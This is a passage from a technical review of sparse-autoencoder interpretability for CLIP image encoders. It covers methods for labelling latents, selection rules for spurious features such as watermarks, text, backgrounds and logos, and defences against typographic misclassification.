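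Masking reduced the number of cases by more than 80%, presumably because it hid the animal from the language model. Yet the labels from heatmaps had the higher AUROC. The generated images may partly explain this, because an image generated from "bird perched on a branch" also contains a branch, which activates the branch latent and raises the wrong label's score. AUROC is therefore a poor test for contextual bias unless the prompts separate the object from its usual surroundings, for example by asking for a bird on a plain floor and for branches without birds.

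### When the cause is elsewhere in the image

Masks and heatmaps show where a latent is active, but the cause may be elsewhere in the image because attention moves information between patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied such cases in a CLIP ViT-L/14, with a Matryoshka autoencoder for each layer. Their method, CaFE, starts from a latent's activation on one patch and works backwards through the autoencoder and the transformer to estimate how much each input patch contributed.

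One latent, named "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor. The attribution instead highlighted spilled pills, and the latent was active only when an image contained both pills and a frowning face. A label based on the most active patch would have described the flooring. Masking would have made this worse by hiding the pills and the face.

An attribution map is an estimate, so the researchers tested it by inserting patches. They began with a blank image, added patches from the original in order of importance, and measured how quickly the latent's activation recovered. Across the layers, it recovered faster when they ordered patches by attribution than by activation, with a modest advantage even for latents that were active at the right place. The test changes the encoder's input, so it is better evidence of cause than a heatmap. However, a few patches on a blank image do not look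 like a normal photograph, and the encoder may process them differently.

Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by hand and counted those that were active away from their cause. They found few before layer 9, all active only on the class token. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. With 100 latents, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 22%, and they acknowledge that the judgments were subjective. Rare concepts tend to be near the end of a Matryoshka dictionary, so the first 100 latents may also be unrepresentative.

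An auditor can check a suspected watermark latent with an insertion test, which needs no attribution method. If the latent is most active on a patch of sky, the auditor inserts only that patch into one blank image and only the corner with the watermark into another. If the corner restores the activation and the sky does not, the heatmap highlighted the wrong region.

### Interpretability metrics that disagree

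Checking thousands of labels one by one takes time, so it would help if a single number could identify the dictionaries or latents worth trusting. Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether common metrics agree. They trained three types of autoencoder on patch activations from DINOv2, an ordinary vision transformer and SigLIP, using three image collections. This gave 27 combinations, each with seven measurements:

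- the share of latents that are active;
- the quality of the reconstruction;
- the distance between the dictionary's directions and real activations;
- the greatest similarity between any two directions;
- the share of latent pairs that are ever active together;
- the monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate a latent resemble each other;
- the autointerpretability score.

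Only three of the 21 pairs of metrics had an absolute correlation above 0.6, and only one of those had the expected sign. As expected, dictionaries with fewer active latents had directions closer to real activations. But their directions were also more similar to each other, whereas sparse autoencoder theory predicts that sparse codes and nearly perpendicular directions go together. The monosemanticity and autointerpretability scores did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other metric.

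Monosemanticity and autointerpretability scores can rank neurons and latents in opposite orders. On the last layer of DINOv2, the original neurons scored higher than the latents on monosemanticity (0.060 against 0.050) but lower on autointerpretability (0.28 against 0.35).

These correlations may not apply to the dictionaries that most researchers use. The basic autoencoders had about half of their 12,288 latents active at once, and the top-k ones had 20%, or about 2,460, while the dictionaries of Ferrando and colleagues had 25 active per patch. The 27 combinations also share encoders, image collections and autoencoder types, so they are not independent. The correlations are still a good reason not to choose a dictionary by one metric alone.

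A small study with human participants gives some support to the autointerpretability score. Chiaburu and colleagues asked volunteers to do the language model's task for two latents, one for branches and one for water. After removing unusable answers, they had 16 participants. On the 14 images where a correlation could be calculated, the participants' scores correlated with the model's at 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87. This suggests that the same images were difficult for both the participants and the model. Two latents are too few to show that the score ranks thousands of latents as people would.

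A latent that responds only to a watermark can get a low monosemanticity score, because it may be active on images of trucks, kitchens and dogs, which do not resemble each other. In a search for artifacts, discarding low-scoring latents before inspection could therefore remove the cleanest watermark latents.

### Comparing latents with human annotations

Human annotations offer a more direct standard, where they exist. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses two annotated collections. CUB records 312 attributes of birds, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO lists the objects in everyday scenes. The paper trains four types of autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on class-token embeddings from CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2.

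They first match latents to attributes. They record whether each latent is active on each image and compare this with the annotation using the F1 score. The score is high only if the latent is active on most images with the attribute and few without it. Since one concept may split across several latents, they build groups of up to three. After choosing a latent, they set aside the images it accounts for and look for another that fits the rest. A group counts as active if any of its members is. Groups always matched the annotations better than single latents.

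A latent matched to an attribute may still be responding to something that accompanies it. For example, the top images for one latent matched to "sports ball" were four tennis scenes, one of which showed no ball. To distinguish such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute. The model changed a bird's plain breast to a spotted one, for instance, or removed an umbrella from a street scene. They obtained 2,933 usable pairs of bird images and 2,534 of scenes.

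For each pair, the response of a matched group is 1 if it switches on after the edit, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. The final score is

average response for added attributes − average response for removed attributes.

If adding spots switches the "spotted" group on in 40% of pairs and off in 5%, and switches the "solid" group on in 5% and off in 30%, the score is 0.35 − (−0.25) = 0.60. In the scenes, objects are only removed, so the first term is zero.

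Untrained autoencoders and random activations scored near zero, so the test detects learned concepts. Monosemanticity was nearly the same for trained autoencoders, untrained ones and random activations, which is further evidence against relying on it.

Good matching did not guarantee a response to the edit. With top-k autoencoders on CLIP embeddings of birds, matching improved up to 2,048 latents, while the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On the scenes, the two scores were nearly uncorrelated across autoencoders for groups of latents and negatively correlated for single latents. Chance is part of the reason, because even an untrained autoencoder matches the annotations better as it grows and offers more latents to choose from. Anyone who searches tens of thousands of latents for the best match to "watermark" has the same problem, and should compare the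 result with that from an untrained dictionary of the same size.

Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes. That advice conflicts with the need for wide dictionaries to capture rare artifacts, and it is based on relatively small, specialised collections. Rarity was a problem in their data too. Birds with purple underparts are very rare in CUB, and none of the four top images for the group matched to that attribute showed it. A wide dictionary still seems the better choice for finding watermarks, as long as each promising latent must then pass a test with edited images.

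The edits need checking as well. An automatic classifier approved 2,504 of the edited scenes, but people rejected 36% of these, mostly because part of the object remained. Groups matched to attributes that nobody had edited also changed in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but it still makes one latent switching on after one edit weak evidence that its name fits.

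### A minimum check for the label "watermark"

The same paired design works for a latent labeled "watermark" and is easier to carry out, because adding a watermark does not require a generative model.

1. Take 50 unmarked photographs of varied subjects, including some from the application. Crop and resize them first, because CLIP's usual preprocessing cuts images to a square and could remove a mark near the edge.
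2. Add a watermark to a copy of each photograph. Vary the wording, position, size and opacity.
3. Make more copies with near misses in the same place, such as a caption, a date stamp and a translucent box without letters.
4. Collect photographs of street signs and shop fronts, and paint over the lettering in a copy of each.
5. Take real images with watermarks. Paint over the mark in one copy, and over an equal area elsewhere in another.
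6. Record the latent's activation on every version, and count how often each change raises or lowers it.

Comparing two versions of the same photograph removes most of the variation between subjects, so the test can detect smaller responses than a comparison with random images. The near misses then show which label fits.

| What activates the latent | Better label |
|---|---|
| Watermarks, but none of the near misses | watermark |
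| Watermarks, captions and date stamps, but not signs | text added to a photograph |
| Watermarks, captions, date stamps and signs | printed text |
| Watermarks and the empty box | translucent overlay |
| Watermarks, but only on trucks | truck with a watermark |

If none of the 50 captions activates the latent, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, so a label that will support an important decision needs more pairs. A watermark may split across latents by position or colour, so it also helps to record the latents with similar labels and count a response from any of them.

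A latent that fails this check may still be a candidate for a spurious feature. For example, a latent that responds to all printed text is mislabeled if it is called "watermark", but a truck classifier could wrongly rely on it just as easily as on one that responds only to watermarks.

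## Selecting likely spurious features among thousands of components

A correct name does not show whether a latent is spurious, because that depends on the class. A latent for beaches is legitimate for the class "seashore" but a possible shortcut for "leatherback sea turtle". The 17,455 latents that Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues studied in ViT-L/14 and the 1,000 ImageNet classes form about 17 million latent-class pairs. Searching the names for "watermark" or "hospital" finds only features that somebody already suspected.

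Selection rules reduce these pairs to a number that people can inspect. Each rule compares a latent's behaviour with an expectation, which must come from class names, class labels, a reference set, attribute names or a human reader. Even methods described as label-free use at least one of these. The selected latents remain candidates until an intervention shows that predictions depend on them.

### Strong latents are usually clearer

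Most latents in a CLIP dictionary are hard to interpret. Dreyer and colleagues gave each latent a clarity score, which is high when the 20 images that activate it most have similar embeddings in a separate CLIP model, and most of the ViT-L/14 latents scored low. Clarity correlated at 0.75 with how strongly the latent activated on those 20 images, so an auditor who starts with the strongest latents will spend less time on ones that are hard to interpret. Latents that were active on more images also tended to be somewhat clearer, contrary to the common assumption that sparser latents are easier to interpret.

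Clarity should only be used to decide which latents to inspect first, because a latent that responds cleanly to watermarks can still score low on both clarity and monosemanticity. Strong activation is also an imperfect sign that a latent influences the prediction. In ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14, some of the most active latents seemed to add nothing to the correct class's score, or even to lower it.

### Relevant latents that fit no expected concept

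Dreyer and colleagues propose two selection rules. One looks for latents that matter to a prediction but match nothing on a list of expected concepts. It selects latent j if

R(j) ≥ τ₁ and s(j) ≤ τ₂.

Here R(j) is the latent's relevance, an attribution score that estimates how much the similarity between the image and the class prompt would fall if the latent were switched off, and s(j) is the SemanticLens score of the best-fitting expected concept. An auditor chooses both thresholds. The watermark latent in the earlier naming example had a best score of −0.02 on a list of object names, so this rule would select it if it contributed enough to the prediction.

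To search a whole dictionary without choosing a prompt, they selected latents by activation instead of relevance. They kept latents that had an average activation above 3.0 on their top 20 images and poorly matched the class names of ImageNet-21k. In ViT-L/14, the selected latents included some for image captions, watermarks, the letter O or digit 0, car logos and electronics brands. These are plausible candidates that nobody had to name in advance, but the examples do not show what share of the selected latents would harm a classifier.

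The results depend heavily on which concepts are on the list. If a legitimate concept is missing, the rule wrongly flags its latent, as with a latent for pairs of similar objects. It can miss a spurious feature that matches a listed concept. For example, the beach latent fits "seashore" well, so a list of all ImageNet classes hides it even when the class under study is the sea turtle. A list of only the parts and properties of turtles would reveal it, but someone would then have to write a list for every class. The rule would also miss background latents with animal labels.

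### Relevance far above what is usual for the class

Their other rule compares a latent's relevance with its usual relevance for the same class. Dreyer and colleagues applied it to ViT-B/16 as follows.

1. Take every fifth ImageNet training image, which gives about 200 per class. For each class, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every latent's relevance to the class prompt.
2. Find images of other classes that score highly on the same prompt, above the class's own mean score minus 1.5 standard deviations.
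3. On these images, compute z = (R − μ)/σ for each latent.
4. Flag latents with z above 3 and at least ten non-zero activations.
5. Inspect the flagged latents by hand.

The paper reports over 220 failure cases, and its counts for the four kinds add up to 232. The last two columns of the table show the change in AUROC when the researchers used fuller prompts, where AUROC measures how well the model tells true images of the class from the misleading ones.

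| Kind of failure | Cases | Full class name | Full name and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | 76 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns | 78 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
| Written text in the image | 21 | +0.068 | +0.117 |
| Spurious correlations | 57 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

The word "crane" is ambiguous because it can mean a bird or a machine. "Egyptian cat" is a compound noun, and an image can presumably match part of the phrase without showing the animal. Ambiguous words and compound nouns make up 154 of the 232 cases, or about two thirds, and are largely problems with the prompt. An auditor can therefore save work by rewording the prompt before investigating a flagged latent. If the misleading images then stop scoring highly, the wording was probably the problem. Rewording had no effect on spurious correlations.

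It is unclear how many spurious correlations the rule itself found. The evaluation added 50 artifacts already known from earlier work on ImageNet, and the paper does not specify whether the 57 cases include them. If they do, the rule found only seven. The paper also does not report how many flagged latents the reviewers rejected, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

Dreyer and colleagues then compared text prompts with linear classifiers trained on image embeddings. Text prompts were more robust to spurious correlations but clearly worse on ambiguous wording and written text. This makes sense because a linear classifier doesn't use the class name but learns whatever accompanies the class in its training images. In the same study, a melanoma classifier learned to use the redness of the picture. However, the misleading images came mostly from failures of text prompts, which puts text prompts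 at a disadvantage on them. The 50 known artifacts and the linear classifiers' training images both come from ImageNet, so that part of the comparison may be unfair to the classifiers. Larger encoders did better on the test images with both approaches.

The rule also has a blind spot that follows from its formula. Suppose a latent adds the same amount r to the score on a share p of the class's reference images and nothing on the rest. Its mean relevance is pr and its standard deviation is r√(p(1 − p)). If it also adds r on an image from another class, then

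z = (r − pr) / (r√(p(1 − p))) = √((1 − p)/p).

The z-score is above 3 only if fewer than 10% of the class's images contain the feature. A logo on 5% of the garbage trucks gives z = 4.4, but a logo on half of them gives z = 1. The rule therefore misses the shortcuts that are most common in a class. Reference images from a source without the logo would solve this, but only someone who already suspected the logo would know which source to choose.

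The amount r cancels out of the formula, so a latent with a negligible effect can get the same z as one with a large effect. Also requiring a minimum relevance would remove many of these false alarms.

### Latents that flip predictions on badly fitting images

DIAL and DIAL+ go further and remove the selected features automatically. Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, apply both to zero-shot classification. DIAL needs the names of the spurious attributes, such as "male" and "female" for CelebA. It uses zero-shot classification to split the images by attribute, then scores each latent by

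(mean activation with the attribute − mean activation without it) × cosine between the latent's direction and the attribute's text embedding.

The method selects the highest-scoring latents until they account for a chosen share of the total score. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, using the activation difference alone gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.9%, while using the cosine alone gave 50.3%. A latent's activations on images were thus a better guide to spurious features than the text closest to its direction.

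DIAL+ does not take attribute names. Its detection procedure has four steps.

1. Classify each image with the class prompts, and treat the predicted class as its label.
2. Switch off each latent in turn and record those whose removal changes the prediction for that image.
3. Find images that fit badly with their predicted class. An image fits badly if it is closer to the centre of another class, or if most of its nearest neighbours have a different predicted class.
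4. Count how often each latent flips a prediction on the badly fitting images, and select the latents with the highest counts.

The centre of a class is a weighted average of its images' mean embedding and its text embedding. DIAL's published settings for CelebA give the text embedding all the weight. With these settings, if the centres use the same prompts as the classifier, the closest centre is always that of the predicted class, so only the neighbour test can find badly fitting images.

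Both methods then subtract the part of the embedding that lies along the selected directions, but only for the badly fitting images. The table gives worst-group accuracy. FMOW is a satellite image dataset with 62 classes, and BiomedCLIP is a CLIP-style model trained on medical images.

| Dataset and encoder | Zero-shot | DIAL | DIAL+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 83.4% |
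| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 73.35% | 85.24% | 85.15% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 41.4% | 52.8% | 42.3% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 31.9% | 68.7% | 69.2% |
| FMOW, ViT-L/14 | 18.1% | 19.9% | 19.2% |
| ISIC, BiomedCLIP | 42.2% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| COVID-19, BiomedCLIP | 44.8% | 48.3% | 48.3% |

The gains are large on CelebA, on ISIC, and on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, and average accuracy fell by less than two points, if at all. On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, DIAL gained over eleven points, but DIAL+ gained less than one. Yalavarthi and colleagues suggest that land and water backgrounds are too varied for a short description to capture. That might explain why DIAL did not gain more, but DIAL+ uses no description, so its detection step must have failed for another reason. The COVID-19 percentages match 13 and 14 correct answers out of 29, so that improvement may come from a single image.

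The choice of dictionary also affects accuracy. With DIAL on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 41.5% to 68.7% across three types of autoencoder. On the COVID-19 data, a batch top-k autoencoder reduced worst-group accuracy to 20.7%, far below the level without any treatment.

These results measure accuracy after removal, so they are weaker evidence about whether the selection picks out spurious latents. Removing a legitimate latent can also flip a prediction. If an image scores 0.01 higher for "blond" than for "dark", removing a hair-colour latent that contributes 0.012 to the difference will flip the prediction. The only protection against selecting this latent is the restriction to badly fitting images, where spurious features are supposedly more common.

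The flip test misses features that are split across latents. Suppose two water latents each contribute 0.03 to a lead of 0.04 for "waterbird". Removing either one would leave the prediction unchanged, but removing both would reverse it. This problem would grow with the size of the dictionary.

Images that share a strong artifact may also fit well with the wrong class. In the X-ray data of Kauffmann and colleagues, embeddings clustered more by source than by diagnosis. A negative scan from the GitHub collection would therefore have many positive GitHub scans as neighbours. If the classifier called them all positive, the scan's prediction would match those of its neighbours, and the procedure would not count the scan as a poor fit.

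DIAL+ is "label-free" in that it uses no class or group labels for individual images, but it needs class names, and someone must choose its settings. The published search algorithm takes texts for two opposing spurious concepts and looks for settings that leave the images equally close to both. For DIAL+, Yalavarthi and colleagues instead look for settings that reduce the number of badly fitting images. The search ranges still varied by dataset and encoder, and a user with a new dataset would have to choose them without group labels to check the result.

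### Sorting latents into target, context and bias

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) uses class labels to find concepts that are common in a class but not essential to it. Concepts needed to recognise the class, such as a turtle's shell, are called targets, and all others are context. A context concept that is unusually strong in the class is a bias concept. For leatherback sea turtles, the beach is a bias concept, appearing in about 75% of the class's ImageNet pictures.

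To separate targets from context, they use each latent's activation map to mask parts of the image. Let P be the cosine similarity between the image and the class name. For each latent and class, they average two ratios over 128 training images:

- necessity N = P(original image) / P(image with the latent's region hidden);
- sufficiency S = P(image showing only the latent's region) / P(original image).

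The alignment score is A = (N + S)/2. In one picture of a freight car, hiding the "freight train" region lowered the similarity from 0.25 to 0.20, and showing only that region raised it to 0.27, so N = 1.25, S = 1.08 and A = 1.17. Hiding the graffiti or the railway tracks barely changed the similarity, and showing either one alone lowered it, so both counted as context.

A latent is a target if its A is high compared with the other latents for the class. Among the rest, a latent is a bias concept if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for context latents. This method found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class across ImageNet, a food dataset and a scene dataset, including necklaces on mannequins, East Asian settings for bridegrooms and New York City for ice rinks.

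Choi and Lim validated several parts of the method.

- They chose the best latent for each annotated attribute in six datasets and used it to predict the attribute on new images. The average F1 score was 0.72, compared with 0.58 and 0.43 for methods based on captions from two multimodal models.
- Activation maps matched annotated regions in everyday scenes better than attention maps from the same two models did, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.399 against 0.302 and 0.098.
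- For known biases, they retrieved ten images per spurious attribute and counted how many showed it. The share was 100% on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 73% to 74% on three versions of NICO++, a collection of objects in varied contexts. The best competing method got 60% to 67% on NICO++.
- Three CLIP models trained on different data agreed closely about which concepts were targets, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.875 (1 is perfect agreement).

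The NICO++ result is the best evidence for the selection rule. Two competing methods also scored 100% on Waterbirds and CelebA, so those datasets can no longer be used to distinguish good methods from very good ones. The attribute test used annotations to choose the latents, so it shows that the dictionary contains suitable latents but not that the rule would select them. Choi and Lim chose their thresholds by how cleanly they split the scores into clusters, but a clean split can still put a concept on the wrong side.

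The main risk is circularity, because the method relies on CLIP itself to determine what is essential to a class. Choi and Lim tested this with 100 albatrosses pasted onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP's average similarity was higher on the ocean (0.281) than on the forest (0.252). But on the two backgrounds, "ocean" had alignment scores of only 0.83 and 0.88, compared with 1.05 and 1.15 for "seabird", so the method correctly treated the ocean as context.

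The more CLIP relies on a spurious feature, the more likely ConceptScope is to misclassify it as essential to the class. Suppose hiding a haulage firm's logo lowers the similarity to "garbage truck" from 0.25 to 0.20, and showing only the logo raises it to 0.26. The logo then has A = 1.15, well above the average of 1.01 for target concepts, so ConceptScope would classify it as essential to garbage trucks. Agreement between the three CLIP models offers limited protection, because they all learned from web captions and may share the same bias.

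ConceptScope also discards many latents before comparing classes. It keeps only those whose activation, averaged over all 257 tokens of an image, exceeds 0.5 on at least one image. A watermark latent active on a single patch would need an activation of about 128 there, while a latent for sand that covers the whole picture needs only 0.5 per patch. Another filter removes latents active on too many images, leaving 3,103 of 32,768. The alignment score then covers only the 20 strongest latents per class. These choices suit backgrounds and large objects, but for small marks the maximum over patches is again a better measure than the average.

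Finally, a bias concept describes the dataset, and a model may not depend on it, though there is some indirect evidence that models do. Across 34 ImageNet models, accuracy was highest on images where the target and bias concepts were both strong, and lower where the target was strong but the bias concept was weak. However, images with a weak bias concept may also be harder for other reasons, such as unusual lighting or viewpoint.

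### Counting words in the captions of top-ranked images

It is also possible to select features without a dictionary. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, start from a query such as "person" and a collection of images that all show people. A captioning model describes every image, and a language model extracts the objects, settings and descriptions mentioned. The encoder then ranks the images by similarity to the query. For each extracted item e, the score is

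Δ(e) = share of top-ranked images that mention e − share of all images that mention e.

They resample the images 1,000 times and report items whose 95% interval excludes zero, usually also requiring a shift of at least five percentage points. For "person", 20 items passed in at least one of the encoders. Fifteen results could be compared with a second collection of faces, and 14 of them shifted in the same direction there. The exception was "smiling" in a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B.

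Parent and colleagues prove that an imperfect captioning model does not reverse the direction of a shift on average. If the model mentions e in a share α of the images that contain it and a share β of those that do not, the expected shift is (α − β) times the true one. The proof assumes that these error rates are the same for top-ranked images and the rest. It also offers little help with faint marks, because with α = 0.02 and β = 0.001, a true shift of 40 points gives an expected shift of only 0.8, well below the minimum.

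The method doesn't isolate causes either. If smiling people in the collection are also closer to the camera, the encoder may be responding to the distance. The method still usefully complements a dictionary search because its errors come from different sources.

### Combining rules that use different information

The rules differ in the supervision they use and in what they are likely to get wrong.

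| Rule | Supervision | Likely false alarm | Likely miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant but unexpected | class names, list of expected concepts, human reader | legitimate concept not on the list | background that is on the list |
| Unusually relevant for the class | class names, class labels, reference set, human reader | other meaning of a class name | logo on more than 10% of the class |
| DIAL | class names, attribute names | latent shared by the attribute and the class | attribute that nobody named |
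| DIAL+ | class names, chosen settings | legitimate latent on a borderline image | feature split across latents |
| ConceptScope | class names, class labels | common but harmless context | small mark, or context that CLIP treats as essential |
| SPELUNKA | query, images of one concept | companion of the real cause | mark that captions omit |

An auditor who requires several rules to agree will lose many real candidates, because each rule misses a different kind of feature. For example, the test for unusual relevance works best when fewer than 10% of the class's images contain the feature, while ConceptScope needs the feature to be common. It is better to keep the features selected by any rule and start by inspecting those that several rules selected.

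A person should then review each candidate before anyone removes it. DIAL+ skips this step, so it could remove a legitimate feature without anyone noticing, especially where there are no group labels to measure the damage. The reviewer needs to see the record stored with the latent's label, the class name, and the images on which the rule selected the latent.

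## Text, watermarks, backgrounds and people: what has been found

Researchers who inspect CLIP image encoders repeatedly find features for written text, watermarks and logos, backgrounds, and the demographic attributes of people. The evidence is best for written text, where suppressing a few attention heads changes how the model classifies images. The evidence for watermarks is mostly a handful of example images.

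### Written text

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that respond to the same subject whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written name. If the encoder treats a word much like the thing it names, a word in the picture can mislead a classifier. Researchers call this a typographic attack. In one example, CLIP classified a cat as a goose because the word "Goose" was written over the picture.

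In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched five OpenCLIP vision transformers, from ViT-B/16 to the much larger ViT-bigG/14, for the attention heads that carry this information.

1. For each attention layer in the last fifth of the network, they trained a sparse dictionary with a separate encoder for every head, so that each latent belongs to one head.
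2. They gave each latent Dreyer and colleagues' clarity score, based on how similar its top images are to CLIP. Latents for text tend to score low, because a book cover and a product label have little in common except lettering.
3. They also gave each latent a text score, using unlabeled images with a word added in a strip along one edge.
4. They averaged the scores over each head and selected heads with unusually low clarity or unusually high text scores for their layer.
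5. In the selected heads, they moved all the class token's attention from the patches to the class token itself, so these heads could no longer bring it information from the patches.

The text score uses a gradient. If the class token gives token j an attention weight aⱼ, and that token would contribute gⱼ to the latent, the latent's total input from the head is b = Σ aⱼgⱼ. Slightly raising the attention score of token j changes b at the rate

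aⱼ(gⱼ − b).

A positive value means that more attention to the token would strengthen the latent. Let T be the average of the positive values over patches with text, and R the average over the other patches. The text score, T/(T + R), is near 1 for a latent that depends on the text and 0.5 for one that depends equally on both kinds of patches.

The table gives zero-shot accuracy averaged over the five models. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT are existing collections of pictures of objects with misleading words. For the last column, Liu and colleagues used an image-editing model to add neon signs, billboards, watermarks and other text to ImageNet pictures.

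| Heads suppressed | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Low clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| High text score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

The loss on ordinary images averaged one point, but it was 3.3 points for ViT-bigG/14 with the clarity score. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large for a text-free image reduced that loss to 0.4 points, though it also weakened protection against misleading words.

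For comparison, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of late heads for each model, each the same size as the set selected by clarity. Suppressing a random set changed accuracy on images with misleading words by an average of −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the model. Suppressing the heads selected by clarity raised accuracy by 12.8 to 23.3 points. This beat the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG/14. These results are good evidence that the late layers contain heads with a particular role in typographic attacks. In ViT-B/16, whose layers run from 0 to 11, the clearest examples were heads 7 and 8 of layer 10. The search left out the earlier layers, so it doesn't show whether text processing begins there.

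These heads seem to respond to the shape of writing more than to its meaning. Replacing the added words with scrambled letters hardly changed the ranking of heads by text score in ViT-B/16 (a rank correlation of 0.98) and changed it moderately in ViT-H/14 (0.79). In ViT-B/16, a ranking made with blank strips predicted the effect of suppressing each head about as well as one made with real words, so some of its "text" heads may respond to borders. In ViT-H/14, rankings made with strips without writing predicted this effect much less accurately.

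The clarity score becomes less reliable when the same few words appear in many images, which matters for auditing. When the added text came from a set of only five words, the correlation between a head's clarity ranking and the effect of suppressing it fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B/16, and from 0.28 to zero in ViT-H/14. The repeated words raised CLIP's similarity scores for unrelated pictures, so the text latents appeared to have a clear subject. The same could happen in a collection where many pictures carry the same agency's name. Using DINOv2, which was trained without captions, to compare the same top images avoided the problem.

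Text latents also appeared in the image encoders of three multimodal language models, including the SigLIP encoder of Gemma 3. Suppressing the selected heads modestly improved how well Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL answered questions about images with misleading text, but did not significantly improve InternVL3.5. Liu and colleagues do not claim that suppressing the selected heads works better than suppressing random ones in these models.

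Suppressing text heads is appropriate only for tasks that don't require reading, such as recognising objects. Liu and colleagues leave to future work how much it impairs legitimate reading, such as answering a question about a menu.

### Watermarks and logos

A watermark latent usually activates on the overlaid mark, and its top images have otherwise unrelated subjects. Dreyer and colleagues found such latents in ViT-L/14. In Liu and colleagues' published example images, text latents responded to stock-photo watermarks as well as to product labels, book covers and engraved plaques. Similar examples came from the image encoders of the multimodal language models.

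These examples cover two latents per encoder with four images each. They show that some text latents respond to watermarks, but not how many do or whether any respond only to watermarks. Searching the labels for "watermark" may therefore return general text latents, and the latent that responds to an agency's mark may be labeled "text".

The tests with scrambled letters and blank strips suggest some likely confusions. A head that responds to scrambled letters may also respond to a script the model cannot read, so the label "foreign script" would be too narrow. This needs its own test, because scrambled letters are not a real foreign script. A head that responds to blank strips may respond to the bar behind a caption even when it is empty.

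An older study of ordinary ImageNet classifiers provides better evidence that a prediction can depend on a watermark. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, searched for small changes to an image x₀ that make a classifier confident in a chosen class k:

maximise log p(k | x) subject to ‖x − x₀‖₁.₅ ≤ ε,

with all pixels kept in their valid range. The norm adds up the pixel changes raised to the power 1.5. With a power of 2, the changes spread over the background, while a power of 1 concentrated them in a few pixels with unnatural colours. For the class "Granny Smith", the method revealed a watermark as a spurious feature, which Boreiko and colleagues trace to a bias in the training images. They report that the finding carried over to other ImageNet classifiers.

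The method doesn't need a list of possible artifacts, because the optimisation produces the suspicious mark. However, it needs a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes, because on an ordinary network the optimisation can raise the score without adding anything a person would recognise. It would therefore be hard to use on a standard CLIP encoder.

The truck-logo experiment is better evidence of dependence in CLIP than any collection of top images. The X-ray annotations are a less certain case. A watermark is useful for filtering out stock photographs, but like a logo, it is spurious in a classifier for fruit or vehicles.

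### Backgrounds

Background latents, such as those for beaches or branches, often respond across a large part of the image. Their heatmaps are useful only for local latents, such as one for the texture of snow or forest. Attention heads can also represent backgrounds, as the location head in TextSpan's results did.

An encoder can recognise a background without relying on it to classify the object. Suppose a water latent has activation a and direction d. Before the embedding is rescaled, the latent changes the difference between the scores for "waterbird" and "landbird" by

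a d·(t₁ − t₂),

where t₁ and t₂ are the text embeddings of the two prompts. If d is perpendicular to t₁ − t₂, the latent can identify water perfectly and have no direct effect on the choice between the birds. The same latent could still affect a choice between "ship" and "lorry".

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, tried to separate these two roles in attention heads. They used Waterbirds images in which the bird and background did not match, and measured each head's contribution to the choice between the two classes. They then compared the images the model misclassified with those it classified correctly. They treated heads with a larger share of the contributions on the misclassified images as candidate spurious heads. This procedure uses group labels, but these can come from CLIP's own zero-shot predictions.

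They next looked for the heads that mattered when the model had to name the background instead of the bird, and found a different head in ViT-B/16. Suppressing the background head sharply reduced the model's ability to name the background, while suppressing the heads behind the mistakes had much less effect. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the latter represent the association between background and bird class. A simpler explanation is also possible, which is that the background information in these heads happens to point towards one of the bird prompts. Either way, the head that best recognises a scene may not be the one to remove. (The paper calls the background head "L11H16", which must be a misprint because ViT-B/16 has only 12 heads per layer.)

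Mean-ablating the suspected heads raised worst-group accuracy from 49.7% to 62.5% in ViT-B/16, from 44.5% to 51.8% in ViT-L/14 and from 50.3% to 60.5% in ViT-H/14. In ViT-L/14, this changed only one head. The full method, which also uses descriptions written by GPT-4o to amplify differences between waterbirds and landbirds in other heads, reached 73.3%, 74.6% and 71.3%, respectively. Amplification alone reached 67.3%, 72.9% and 69.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from strengthening the bird signal rather than removing the background.

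The heads found on Waterbirds helped little on CounterAnimal, a dataset of 45 kinds of animal in common and uncommon surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. ViT-B/16 was 21.1 points less accurate on the pictures with uncommon surroundings, and applying the method with the Waterbirds heads reduced this gap only to 20.7 points. For the two larger models, the gap shrank by 0.2 and 1.1 points. Other heads may encode information about the relevant backgrounds, or the pictures with uncommon surroundings may be harder for other reasons.

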